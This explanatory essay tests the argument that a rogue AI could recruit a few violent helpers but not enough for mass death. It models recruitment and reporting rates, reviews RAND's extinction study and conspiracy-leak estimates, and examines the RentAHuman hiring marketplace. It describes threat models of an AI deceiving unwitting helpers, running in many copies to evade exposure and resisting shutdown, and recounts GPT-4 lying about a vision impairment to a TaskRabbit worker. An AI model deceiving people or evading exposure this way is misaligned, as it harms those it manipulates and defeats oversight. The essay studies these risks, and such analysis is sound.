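# Could an AI recruit a few people for violence but not enough to cause mass death?

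## The argument and what it assumes

People who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) generally worry about two paths to disaster. In the first, people use a very capable AI to make or deliver weapons. In the second, people lose control of an AI, which then causes harm without anyone's direction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) summarized the debate this way in September 2026, when researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were warning that rogue AI could destroy humanity.

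Most ways of killing people involve physical work, such as building, carrying, driving or releasing something. Until robots can do that work, an AI that was no longer under human control would have to get people to do it by paying, persuading or deceiving them. Some people find this reassuring. They accept that an AI might find a handful of people willing to commit violence, but doubt that it could find enough to kill on a vast scale, because most people would refuse and some of those would go to the police.

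The argument has no single author, and its parts appear in blog posts and magazine articles more often than in journals, as is common for arguments against catastrophic AI risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) observes that such scepticism gets plenty of media coverage but little rigorous academic treatment. The paper reconstructs three popular arguments as numbered premises and asks whether each premise is true. The argument about recruitment can be examined the same way once a few terms are defined.

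### Helpers, mass death and extinction

A helper is a person who carries out a physical part of a harmful plan that an AI directs. One plan can involve both knowing helpers, who understand that their task is meant to harm people, and unwitting helpers, who do not know what their task is for.

Mass death here means at least a million deaths. The figure is an arbitrary convention, but the debate needs a fixed number. Swoboda and colleagues found that both critics and believers use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk interchangeably.

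*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, the death of everyone, from two outcomes that people could survive: a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Extinction would mean more than eight billion deaths, over 8,000 times the threshold for mass death. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, gives the example of a pathogen that kills 99.99 percent of humanity. More than 800,000 people would still be alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

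### The five premises

In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

1. Few people will knowingly help to kill. Of all the people an AI could approach, only a small share would agree to a task that they understood to be murderous.
2. Each helper can kill only a few. The number of deaths stays roughly in proportion to the number of people who take part.
3. Those who refuse will raise the alarm. Enough of them will tell someone able to intervene, while there is still time to stop the plan.
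4. Helpers must know what they are doing. An AI cannot get the work done by people who take it for something harmless.
5. The AI has no substitute for them. Machines cannot do the work that the helpers would have done.

An AI might therefore get people to carry out a few killings, but it would run out of helpers, or someone would expose it, long before it caused mass death.

The conclusion depends on all five assumptions. The rarity of willing killers would not prevent mass death by itself, because a small share of eight billion people is still a large number. If one person in ten thousand would knowingly help, that makes more than 800,000 people worldwide, and if each of them killed two others, more than 1.5 million people would die. To find each willing person, an AI would have to approach about ten thousand people, and the argument relies on some of the other 9,999 reporting what they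 heard. If nobody did, an AI that can hold many conversations at once could keep asking. Reporting would not be enough by itself either, because if most people agreed to help, few would be left to report the AI, and the official who received a report might also be willing to help.

Anyone who makes the argument has already conceded that an AI could recruit a few people, so the argument depends on a limit to how many deaths each helper can cause. A person with a gun may kill several people before the police stop him, but a person who released a contagious pathogen could start an outbreak that kept killing without further help. If such a weapon exists and one person can release it, a single recruit may be enough to cause mass death, however many others refused.

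People can refuse to help with a violent plan, or report it, only if they know about it. A courier who thinks a parcel is an ordinary delivery has no reason to turn the job down and nothing to tell the police, so people's scruples would not hinder an AI that could work entirely through unwitting helpers. And if machines can do the work, the AI does not need people, so even widespread refusal would not stop it.

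All five premises are matters of degree, and weakness in one may be tolerable if another holds firmly. A population that reports nearly every recruitment attempt can contain more willing killers without disaster than one that ignores such attempts. The premise about the alarm also assumes that whoever receives the warning believes it and can still act on it. Axios describes, as a theoretical possibility, a rogue AI that could copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Exposure would do much less to stop such a system than to stop a human conspiracy, whose members the police can arrest.

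### From a few killings to mass death

The argument combines the claim that an AI could get a few people killed with the claim that it could not cause mass death, and each claim needs its own evidence. If an AI talked someone into committing murder, that would establish the first claim but barely affect the case for the second. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that each step from an initial failure to a worldwide catastrophe needs its own argument, and that proof of serious harm does not prove a complete route to extinction.

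Their caution is aimed at people who infer the end of the world from small harms, but it applies equally to people who take comfort from small numbers. A million deaths can accumulate through separate killings, each with its own helper, in which case every refusal reduces the total. They can also spread from a single act, as in an epidemic. Most refusals then change nothing, and the ones that matter come from people the plan cannot do without or people who report it in time. Much of the disagreement about the argument arises because people have different cases in mind.

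### Noah Smith's two arguments

The economist and blogger Noah Smith supplied two of the parts. In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, Smith (2023) argued, a few months after ChatGPT's release, against the idea that large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, might wipe out humanity. He listed six ways humanity could die out quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons and extermination by robots, and asked how a system that can only talk could cause any of them. He thought it could teach terrorists only what a determined reader could already look up. Otherwise, it would have to talk people into destroying themselves. He quoted a scenario in which AIs steal money, trick a laboratory into making a dangerous organism and pay someone to release it. In the terms above, the laboratory's staff are unwitting helpers, and the person who takes the money may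 be a knowing one.

Smith's first argument is that if there are people who would release a bioweapon for pay, "some zealot or maniac or despot will eventually walk up and pay them". The danger would then come from the weapons and the people willing to use them, with or without AI, and the remedy would be to control weapons securely enough to withstand human madness.

This supports the recruitment argument less than it may seem to. Smith claims that if willing people exist, AI adds little to the danger they already pose, not that such people are rare. His claim also depends heavily on the word "eventually". A human zealot has to want mass death, possess a suitable weapon and find someone who will release it, and that combination might not occur for centuries. An AI that brought money and expertise, and could approach thousands of people at once, might shorten the wait to a few years. Humanity's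 survival so far doesn't show that willing people are scarce either, since a shortage of zealots with the right weapon could equally explain it.

Smith's second argument is that unless destroying humanity were among the very first bad things a rogue LLM talked people into, organisations would have heard about the earlier ones and would be on their guard against AIs that tell people to do crazy things. This is reasonable for requests that sound strange, such as Smith's own examples of staking all one's money on GameStop shares and cutting off one's left leg. But a request to collect a package for fifty dollars would put nobody on guard, so this argument, too, works only if the helpers can tell that something is wrong.

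Smith has since changed his mind about the danger. In December 2025, he wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* that he was still "not very afraid" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. About two months later, he wrote in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he had become much more worried about catastrophe than he was in 2023. He still thinks he was probably right about the LLMs of early 2023, but he had missed that an LLM can also write code and use it to carry out long tasks. His chief fear is now bioterrorism, in which one person who wants to destroy humanity strips an AI of its safeguards and uses it to take over automated virology laboratories. He says he is not an expert in biology and does not know whether this is possible.

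Smith neither defends nor withdraws his two arguments of 2023. His new scenario bypasses them because nobody in it has to be recruited. A human is the instigator, and automated equipment does the work that laboratory staff would otherwise have to do, or refuse to do. Smith expects economic pressure to push people out of laboratories, as it has begun to push them out of programming. He is calmer about robots in general, and writes that AI "will need humans as its agents in the physical world for years to come". So on his present view, the premise that an AI has no substitute for human helpers holds for most physical work but may fail in laboratories, the one place where a single failure could kill millions.

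### RAND's four requirements

Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate, but not whether it would try. They concluded that nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would most likely leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction by pathogens, though an AI would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. They also found that extremely potent greenhouse gases, made on an industrial scale, could in principle leave the planet uninhabitable.

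Vermeer writes that in each scenario the AI would fail unless it met four conditions. It would need extinction as its objective. It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means to launch missiles or manufacture chemicals. It would need to be able to persuade humans to help and to hide its actions long enough to succeed. Finally, it would need to keep operating without human support, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

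The requirement for human help is the one that bears on the recruitment argument. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes the underlying RAND report as saying that the AI would need to "persuade or deceive" people, with generally capable robots as an alternative to human assistance. Since deceived people can help unwittingly and robots could replace them, the report supports the claim that an AI would need help acting in the physical world, but not that its helpers must know what they are doing or even be human. Vermeer also finds it plausible that someone could build an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without intending to.

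The RAND study also sets its threshold at extinction, and two of the hardest requirements for extinction don't apply to mass death. An attack that killed a million people, or even fifty million, would leave most of the world's power stations running and most of their engineers alive, so the AI would not have to survive without people. It would not have to hunt down isolated communities either. The study is not evidence that AI could not kill millions, because it set that question aside.

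### Control, allies and machines

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) made the opposite criticism of the study. The group argues that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take power, because conquerors seldom do. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 8,000 people in the country. In the group's view, an AI could steal money to hire helpers and, once in control, take as long as it liked to kill everyone else.

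The example shows that an attacker can take control without killing many people, but not that it can do so with few helpers. The Dutch surrendered to an invading army, and the bombers were backed by many soldiers whom a state had already recruited, trained and armed. An AI would need a substitute for those soldiers, and people who make the recruitment argument doubt that it could get one.

Two writers on AI risk have proposed what that something might be. According to the summary of his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (Patel, 2023), the researcher Carl Shulman describes an AI that offers technology and other advantages to countries that collaborate with it, and that builds mechanical armies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs with human-like skills, about as numerous as humans and intent on disempowering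 them, would threaten civilisation even without superhuman intelligence. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a reply to Karnofsky, objects that his argument assumes so many AIs would coordinate smoothly. If an AI can win over a government, it gains that government's soldiers without having to recruit them one at a time, and anyone who would have called the police may find them on the AI's side.

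### Where the evidence lies

A simple formula can relate the number of deaths per helper to how rare willing helpers would have to be and how often people would have to report. The values in the formula have to come from cases.

The argument assumes that few people will knowingly help to kill. The closest parallel is the hiring of strangers online for shootings and sabotage in Europe, which also gives some idea of how often such plans are discovered. Some people have turned to violence after long exchanges with chatbots, which raises the question of whether persuasion can increase the share of people willing to help. Rwanda in 1994 and Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit that shot Jews in occupied Poland, challenge the assumption much more strongly, because in both cases large numbers of ordinary people killed.

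A marketplace where AI agents hire people for errands provides evidence on whether anyone will take orders from software, and whether those who do ask what the errand is for. The second question matters because the argument assumes that helpers must know what they are doing. Cases in which human plotters used people without their knowledge test that assumption directly. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, provides evidence on how many people each helper can kill, because it had money, trained chemists and the intention to kill on a large scale. Soldiers who refused orders to fire show what refusal can achieve when a plan depends on many people. The argument also assumes that an AI has no substitute for those soldiers, which has to be checked against the machines that might one day replace them.

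## A simple model of recruitment, refusal and exposure

A simple model of the recruitment argument needs three quantities. The willingness rate, p, is the share of people an AI approaches who agree to help. The reporting rate, q, is the share who alert someone able to intervene. Deaths per helper, k, is the number of people killed divided by the number of helpers.

### From approaches to deaths

Suppose an AI needs m helpers. If a share p of the people it approaches agree, it has to approach about m/p people. For example, if 1% agree, it has to approach about 100 people for each helper it needs.

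Each person has a probability q of reporting the approach, and so a probability of 1 − q of keeping quiet. If people decide independently of one another, the chance that nobody reports is 1 − q multiplied by itself once for every approach:

chance of no report = (1 − q)^(m/p) ≈ e^(−qm/p)

Here e is about 2.718, and the approximation is close when q is small. The expected number of reports is qm/p, since there are m/p approaches and each has a probability q of producing a report. The chance of no report is about 37% if the expected number is one, and less than one in 20,000 if it is ten.

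On average, the AI can make about 1/q approaches before somebody reports it, and a share p of those approaches produce a helper. It therefore gains about p/q helpers before the first report. If each helper causes k deaths, the AI can cause about k × p/q deaths before it is exposed.

Suppose, with invented values, that one person in a hundred agrees to help (p = 1%) and one in five hundred reports the AI (q = 0.2%). The AI would then gain about five helpers, on average, before the first report. Recruiting five people would take about 500 approaches, with a 37% chance that nobody reports it. Recruiting 500 would take about 50,000 approaches and produce about a hundred reports, and the chance of no reports would be practically zero. A chatbot with millions of users could easily make 50,000 approaches, so in this example reporting limits the AI far more than the effort of asking does.

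With these values, the recruitment argument is right that an AI could well find a handful of helpers without anyone reporting it, but could not find hundreds. This result does not depend much on the exact numbers. If one person in ten thousand were willing to help, there would be about 800,000 such people, and an AI would have to approach everyone on Earth to find them all. Even if only one person in a billion reported it, there would be about eight reports, and the chance of none would be about 0.03%.

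### How many helpers a million deaths would take

Whether a few helpers are enough to cause mass death depends on k, the number of deaths each one causes. A million deaths would take 500,000 helpers if each killed two people, but only ten if each caused 100,000 deaths. The table changes only k and keeps the invented values of p and q.

| Deaths per helper (k) | Helpers needed for a million deaths | Approaches | Expected reports | Chance that nobody reports |
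|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500,000 | 50 million | 100,000 | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 82% |

For any number of deaths D, the expected number of reports is Dq/(kp). Making k, the number of people each recruit could kill, ten times larger has the same effect as making willing people (p) ten times more common or reports (q) ten times rarer. Evidence that very few people would help to kill is therefore not enough to settle the argument without evidence about how many people each of them could kill.

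If k is 2, the argument can hold even if the other values are far off. With p at 1%, to have even a 37% chance of recruiting 500,000 people unreported, the AI would need no more than about one approach in fifty million to lead to a report. The killings would also attract attention, so the AI would have to keep its helpers waiting until it had recruited nearly all of them. But if one helper could kill a million people, the argument would be much weaker. Even if people reported the AI as often as they agreed to help it, at 1% each, it would find its one helper unreported about 37% of the time.

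Because k is an average, it doesn't show whether an attack needs a minimum number of people. A weapon that takes ten people to make and release may kill nobody if only nine join. At a k of 100,000, the formula gives an average reachable toll of 500,000 deaths, but an AI that found only five of the ten helpers it needed might cause none.

In the same formula, deceiving people about the task raises p and lowers q, and a machine that does part of the work raises k.

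### How long groups keep secrets

So far the model counts only reports from people the AI approaches. Helpers who have already agreed can also give a plan away, and *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) is a well-known attempt to estimate how often that happens. Grimes wanted to know whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret for as long as believers suppose.

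Let r be the chance that any one conspirator leaks the secret in a given year. Grimes calls this p, but it is unrelated to willingness to help. In a group of N people, the chance that at least one leaks in a year is 1 − (1 − r)^N. Grimes calls this φ and treats it as the expected number of leaks per year, so the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−tφ). He assumes that a single leak would end a conspiracy, and he leaves out discovery by outsiders.

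Grimes estimated r from three scandals. PRISM was a mass surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The third was unsound forensic work at the FBI. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and worked backwards to r. He put PRISM at 30,000 people and six years, Tuskegee at 6,700 people and 25 years, and the FBI at 500 people and six years. The resulting estimates were about four leaks per million people per year for both PRISM and Tuskegee, and about 245 for the FBI.

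Grimes used the lowest estimate of the leak rate, which favours the conspirators. To keep the chance of exposure below 5%, a group could have at most about 2,500 members if it needed five years of secrecy, 1,257 for ten years and 125 for a century. At the FBI's leak rate, the same formula cuts the ten-year limit to about 21 people.

This supports the claim that an AI could not keep half a million helpers secret for long. Even at the lowest leak rate, they would produce about two leaks a year. But the same calculation gives small groups a low chance of exposure. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, applied the formula to 100 conspirators and found only a 4% chance of exposure within a century. The chance would reach 95% after about 7,327 years. For ten helpers over one year, the chance is about 0.004% at the lowest leak rate and 0.2% at the highest.

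### The correction and the critics

Grimes made a mistake in modelling groups that shrink as their members die. On his graphs, the chance that such a group's secret had already come out eventually fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed this out three days after publication, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes had put a changing leak rate into an equation that holds only for a constant one, and he fixed the equation in a published *Correction* (Grimes, 2016). He had written that the risk for a single event would pass 5% at around 650 participants, and he changed this to around 1,328 participants within ten years. The results for groups of constant size, including the limits for five, ten and a hundred years, did not change.

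The formula also has a limit that matters for plans that move quickly. Because φ is a probability, it cannot exceed one, so even an enormous group gets at most one expected leak a year. The chance of exposure therefore takes at least about three years to reach 95%. Grimes calculated 3.17 years for a supposed conspiracy of 714,000 drug-company employees to suppress a cure for cancer. But at his leak rate, that many people would produce nearly three leaks a year, and counting those leaks directly gives a 95% chance of exposure after about one year. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) later expanded the model to cover claims about COVID-19. Ross reports that in this version, a pandemic hoax involving drug companies, health bodies and researchers had a 95% chance of exposure within 40 weeks.

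The data drew heavier criticism than the mathematics. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, called the group sizes guesswork, since the figure for PRISM was the NSA's entire staff, though perhaps only tens or hundreds of people knew about the programme. He also objected that the sample included no small conspiracies and none that had stayed secret. In the discussion that nmrqip had started, he added that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three estimates, one of them more than 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had cautiously used the lowest.

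The philosopher Kurtis Hagen, in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), takes up another philosopher M Dentith's point that the people who exposed the three scandals were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for instance, revealed misconduct at the FBI that he had taken no part in. Hagen also argues that the Tuskegee secret lasted 40 years, counting from 1932, because the doctors deceived their patients from the start. Grimes had counted only from 1947, after penicillin had become an effective treatment.

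These errors push the estimate in different directions. Counting too many conspirators makes the leak rate per person look too low. If 300 people knew about PRISM instead of 30,000, the rate would be a hundred times higher. Sampling only exposed conspiracies makes the rate look too high, because the best-kept secrets never enter the data. It is hard to say which error is larger, so the rate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. These errors don't undermine the weaker claim that bigger groups are more likely to leak, other things being equal, and Hagen accepts it.

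### Insiders and strangers

Even a perfect estimate of r would not give a value for q. The risk that an insider leaks grows over time, while the risk from strangers grows with each new person the AI asks. Someone who has joined a murderous plan may lose money, face prison or fear the other conspirators if it comes out, so they have much more to lose by telling the police than someone who has just refused a stranger's request to hurt people. Hagen cites work on accounting fraud that covers both the risk that a conspirator reports the fraud and the risk that someone invited to join does.

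q is therefore likely to be much higher than r, at least when the request is plainly violent. If so, a small plan is most likely to be exposed while the AI is still recruiting. In the invented example, an AI that needs ten helpers approaches a thousand people and has an 86% chance of being reported by at least one of them. Once it has ten helpers, the chance that one of them leaks within a year is 0.2%, even at the highest of Grimes's rates. But if only one stranger in 100,000 reported an approach, the AI would get through recruitment unreported 99% of the time, and its helpers would then be unlikely to expose it.

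But strangers are usually worse witnesses than insiders. They may have seen only one message and not know who sent it, what the plan is or whether it was serious. A high reporting rate is of limited use if the reports contain too little to act on.

### Reports that do not stop the plan

The three scandals in Grimes's study also show that people can report wrongdoing without result. Hagen points out that Snowden was not the first to warn about NSA surveillance. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm, with little effect. Snowden later brought proof. A group of Black professionals wrote an editorial against the Tuskegee study and sent it to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, but nothing happened. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters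 to his superiors at the FBI, who ignored them.

In each of these cases, powerful institutions had reasons to protect themselves. Police who hear that an AI is offering money for a murder have no such reason to ignore it, so reports would probably fail less often than they did in these scandals. The police might still take a report for a prank, or be unable to find out who was behind the offer.

To allow for this, let s be the share of reports that lead someone to stop the plan in time, and replace q with q × s. If only one report in ten works, the AI in the invented example gains about 50 helpers instead of five before anyone stops it. Its chance of finding ten helpers before being stopped rises from 14% to 82%. A plan that needs 500,000 helpers is still hopeless, because it would produce 100,000 reports, and 10,000 of those would work. Official indifference therefore helps the AI a great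 deal when k is high but hardly at all when k is low.

A report must also lead to action in time. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, notes that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. A report that leads to arrests after a month can't stop an attack that takes two weeks. But if an AI needs many months to recruit people and assemble equipment, investigators have time to connect reports that seemed trivial on their own.

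### People who influence one another, and AIs that run in many copies

The formula also assumes that each person decides independently, but many people may stay silent for the same reason. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that almost everyone takes the request as a joke and practically nobody reports it. An AI that makes 50,000 approaches then has about a one in ten chance of going unreported, whereas the formula with q fixed at 0.2% gives a chance of practically zero. The very small probabilities in the table therefore depend on the assumption that people's reactions have no common cause.

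Shared reactions can also hurt the AI. If the first report reaches the news, people who receive similar requests will be warier, which lowers p and raises q. Noah Smith's argument that organisations would learn from an AI's earlier misdeeds is sensible on this point. Population averages may also mislead, because people differ. An AI that mostly approached people who were more likely than average to agree would face a higher p and perhaps a lower q.

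Finally, the model assumes that the first effective report ends the plan, which may be wrong for an AI that runs in many copies. Suppose twenty copies each try to recruit ten helpers, and each copy has a 14% chance of succeeding unreported, as in the invented example. If a report about one copy doesn't hinder the others, the chance that at least one succeeds unreported is about 95%.

That condition is unlikely to hold for long, because companies and police would look for more after the first few reports. Expecting it to hold would be absurd if each helper killed only two people. A copy would gain about five helpers and cause about ten deaths before anyone reported it, so a million deaths would take about 100,000 copies and produce about 100,000 reports.

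## A marketplace where AI agents hire people

In the model, an AI finds helpers by approaching people one after another, but on an online marketplace it can describe a task once and wait for people to apply. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched such a marketplace, RentAHuman, in February 2026, and designed it so that AI agents could be customers. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent can write code or book a flight, but it needs a person to collect a parcel.

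### How software hires a person

People looking for work create a profile with their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent can connect to the site through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to other software, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets any program send commands to the site. The agent can then search the profiles and post a task without anyone opening a web page.

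According to RentAHuman's home page, the customer sets the task, the place and the proof required, then chooses a worker or lets an AI agent choose one. The worker does the task and sends in the proof. Once the customer approves it, the company releases the payment from escrow. Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, adds that the company's documentation allows for a person to supervise the agent and approve payments. An owner can therefore let an agent do the hiring by itself and still control the money.

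The first tasks were mostly odd and harmless. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* mentions an AI called "Symbient" that offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign". Other customers wanted restaurant reviews or a package picked up from a post office.

People have carried out at least some of these jobs. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a person who earned $70 for holding up a sign in central Budapest for two hours. The sign read "An AI hired me for this job", but the customer was a Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to try out the site. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video, a task listed without any explanation.

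### Many profiles and few jobs

All the figures for RentAHuman's growth come from the company or its founder. Liteplo claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) reports that the site's own count reached about 392,000 on 11 February, nine days after the launch. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) gives a company figure of 539,000 within two weeks. By December the figure was more than 787,000, so about two thirds of the profiles probably date from the publicity around the launch.

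Many of those people may only have been curious. ADN Radio's *¿Tu jefe es un Bot?* (2026) reported in the first week that only 13% of users had connected a cryptocurrency wallet, which they needed to get paid. But the site had plenty of applicants for the work it offered. ADN Radio also describes a $40 task that attracted 30 applicants and still wasn't done. It may be the $40 parcel collection in San Francisco that, according to Teletica, nobody completed for days. Some users told reporters they received hardly any offers or had trouble getting paid.

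The number of tasks people have done is harder to establish. Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers, downloaded the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. They write that 295 (97.4%) were wholly or partly filled, but their own breakdown by status shows 168 still open, 50 cancelled and only 85 (28%) "assigned", "completed" or "partially filled".

The 295 appears to be a number of workers. One listing can have places for hundreds of people, and the 303 listings had 12,049 places in total, so 295 filled places would be about 2.4%. The true rate may be lower, because another table in the paper gives a fill rate of 0.8%.

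A listing marked "completed" doesn't prove that anyone did the work either. Of the 37 listings with that status, 35 had no worker on record. The researchers suspect that some customers took the work without paying, but customers could also have closed listings that nobody had worked on. To see what the process was like for a worker, one of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The customer never accepted the application or paid.

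A later study also suggests that little work gets finished on the site. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings collected on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Customers had already cancelled 404 of the 779. About half of all the listings (48.5%) required some action in the physical world, and the rest involved work such as writing or online marketing.

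### Who the customers are

Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. Of the 779 listings from May, 676 were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". Customers or the platform assign these labels, and outsiders cannot check them. In the February data, 300 of the 303 listings had a human label, including all those that arrived through MCP or the API, so a worker could have learned almost nothing from the label about whether a person or an agent had written the task.

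Mehta and Deshkumar used a better indicator, the account identifier that the site's server assigns according to how a customer connects. By this measure, 204 listings came through the ordinary website, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The researchers call the API and MCP programmatic channels, and together they account for 99 listings, or 32.7%.

The share of listings that AI agents decided to post could be higher or lower than a third, because a person can send a listing through the API and an agent can operate the ordinary website. There were signs of automation, though. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Some listings told workers to send their results to a web address that works only on the customer's own computer, which makes sense if a program on that computer was set up to read them.

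In YeckehZaare's data, 75% of listings from customers labelled as agents or bots asked for physical action, compared with 45% from customers labelled as human. We would expect this if agents hired people for work they couldn't do themselves. But the 72 listings came from only 20 customer names, and he made his main comparison after looking at the data, so he treats the pattern as a hypothesis for a new study.

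### What customers tried to buy

Mehta and Deshkumar wanted to know what a criminal could buy on such a site. The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars. Two coders independently judged whether each listing was a security concern. They discussed the 24 listings they disagreed about and treated any still in dispute as harmless. The paper reports agreement of 0.86, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That seems too high. If about a sixth of the listings were abusive, 24 disagreements in 303 listings would give a value below 0.8, though even 0.7 would be fairly good.

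The coders then sorted the abusive listings into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as someone else |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account to make it look popular |
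| Requests for login codes | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Registering with a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

These add up to 35 listings, but elsewhere the paper counts 51 as abusive, and it is unclear what the other 16 were. The abstract gives $25 as the median price of abuse, but that is the median for all listings, and those in four of the six classes typically paid less.

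Some of the 51 flagged listings were probably innocent. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance listings were for calls to a public library. The coders also flagged an agent's request for someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona and hand him a cold Pepsi. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes the listing. The researchers worry that an agent could use the same method for something worse, and that a worker who saw only the immediate instructions could not tell.

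Customers also didn't need AI to find people for this kind of work. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research showing that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a conventional hiring site, involved abuse such as creating fake accounts or manipulating social media. This fits Noah Smith's argument that if people will do something harmful for money, some human will eventually pay them. The new marketplace adds a way for a program to find those people without a human recruiter.

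None of the six classes involves violence. The listing that comes closest asked someone to find a named person in San Francisco and contact them face to face. That could be a step towards an attack or a way to deliver a letter.

The absence of violent public listings is weak evidence about private requests. The researchers could not see listings that the site had hidden or deleted, or messages between customers and workers. Anyone planning an attack would also have a reason not to advertise it publicly. Recruiters have hired strangers online for shootings in Europe, so there is a market for such work even if it doesn't appear on RentAHuman.

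### Screening the listings

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether simple filters could have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules based on signs such as wording about creating accounts, or a very large number of places at very low pay. Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings (17.2%). The coders considered 51 of these abusive, and the other was a false positive.

This is a good result for such crude rules, but it probably overstates how well they would work elsewhere. The researchers wrote the rules after the coders had labelled the listings, then tested them on the same listings. They also didn't count obvious tests and spam as false positives. On new listings, the rules would presumably miss some abuse and wrongly flag more customers.

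The test shows that the site could have removed many of these listings cheaply. The researchers saw no sign that anyone was moderating the site in its first weeks, and listings that asked for 100 accounts with shared passwords stayed up for as long as the customer wanted. Such screening works when a listing's text reveals its purpose, so it would be much less useful against a violent plan in which each listing described only an ordinary errand.

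However, a marketplace can look beyond a task's text and see which account posted it, whom the account hired and how it paid. A company that kept these records could connect errands that looked harmless on their own, or help the police do so after a worker became suspicious. An AI that recruited through the site could easily reach workers, but the company would have records of what it did and could close its account.

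### Whether workers ask what a task is for

An AI model had already persuaded a stranger to do a small job in 2023, in a test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, was testing whether the model could gain resources and copy itself without human help. GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for errands. The worker asked, half jokingly, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

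The test showed that a model could invent a plausible excuse when someone questioned it, and that at least one worker would accept the excuse. It didn't show that GPT-4 could hire people on its own. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out later that year that a human had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. The testers concluded that GPT-4 was ineffective at gaining resources and copying itself. Solving a CAPTCHA is also a trivial task, and although the worker asked who the customer was, nothing hinted that anyone might get hurt.

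RentAHuman has removed most of those obstacles. Agents can post tasks directly and don't need to pretend to be human, because people sign up expecting to work for AI. The person who walked in circles in Porto did it for €9, without being told why. This is one case, and the task looked harmless, but it suggests that some people will follow pointless instructions from a stranger if the pay is acceptable and nothing seems wrong. Krook argues that if such a task turned out to be part of a crime, it might be unclear who was legally responsible.

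Application counts give some idea of how people respond when a task does look suspicious. One listing offered $15 to people who would create a new email account and use it to register with a phone service, a common way of producing accounts for spam and fraud. It had 841 views and 87 applications, a rate of about 10%. The average for all 303 listings was 5% or 9%, depending on which of the paper's two totals for applications is used. The request for help with login codes attracted 79 applicants, and a listing seeking someone to impersonate a job candidate attracted 72, compared with a median of 29 for all listings.

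Some people applied to these listings despite the suspicious wording, but applying takes little effort, and none of them had to decide whether to injure someone. Some may not have realised that anything was wrong, and others may have seen the fraud and thought it too minor to matter.

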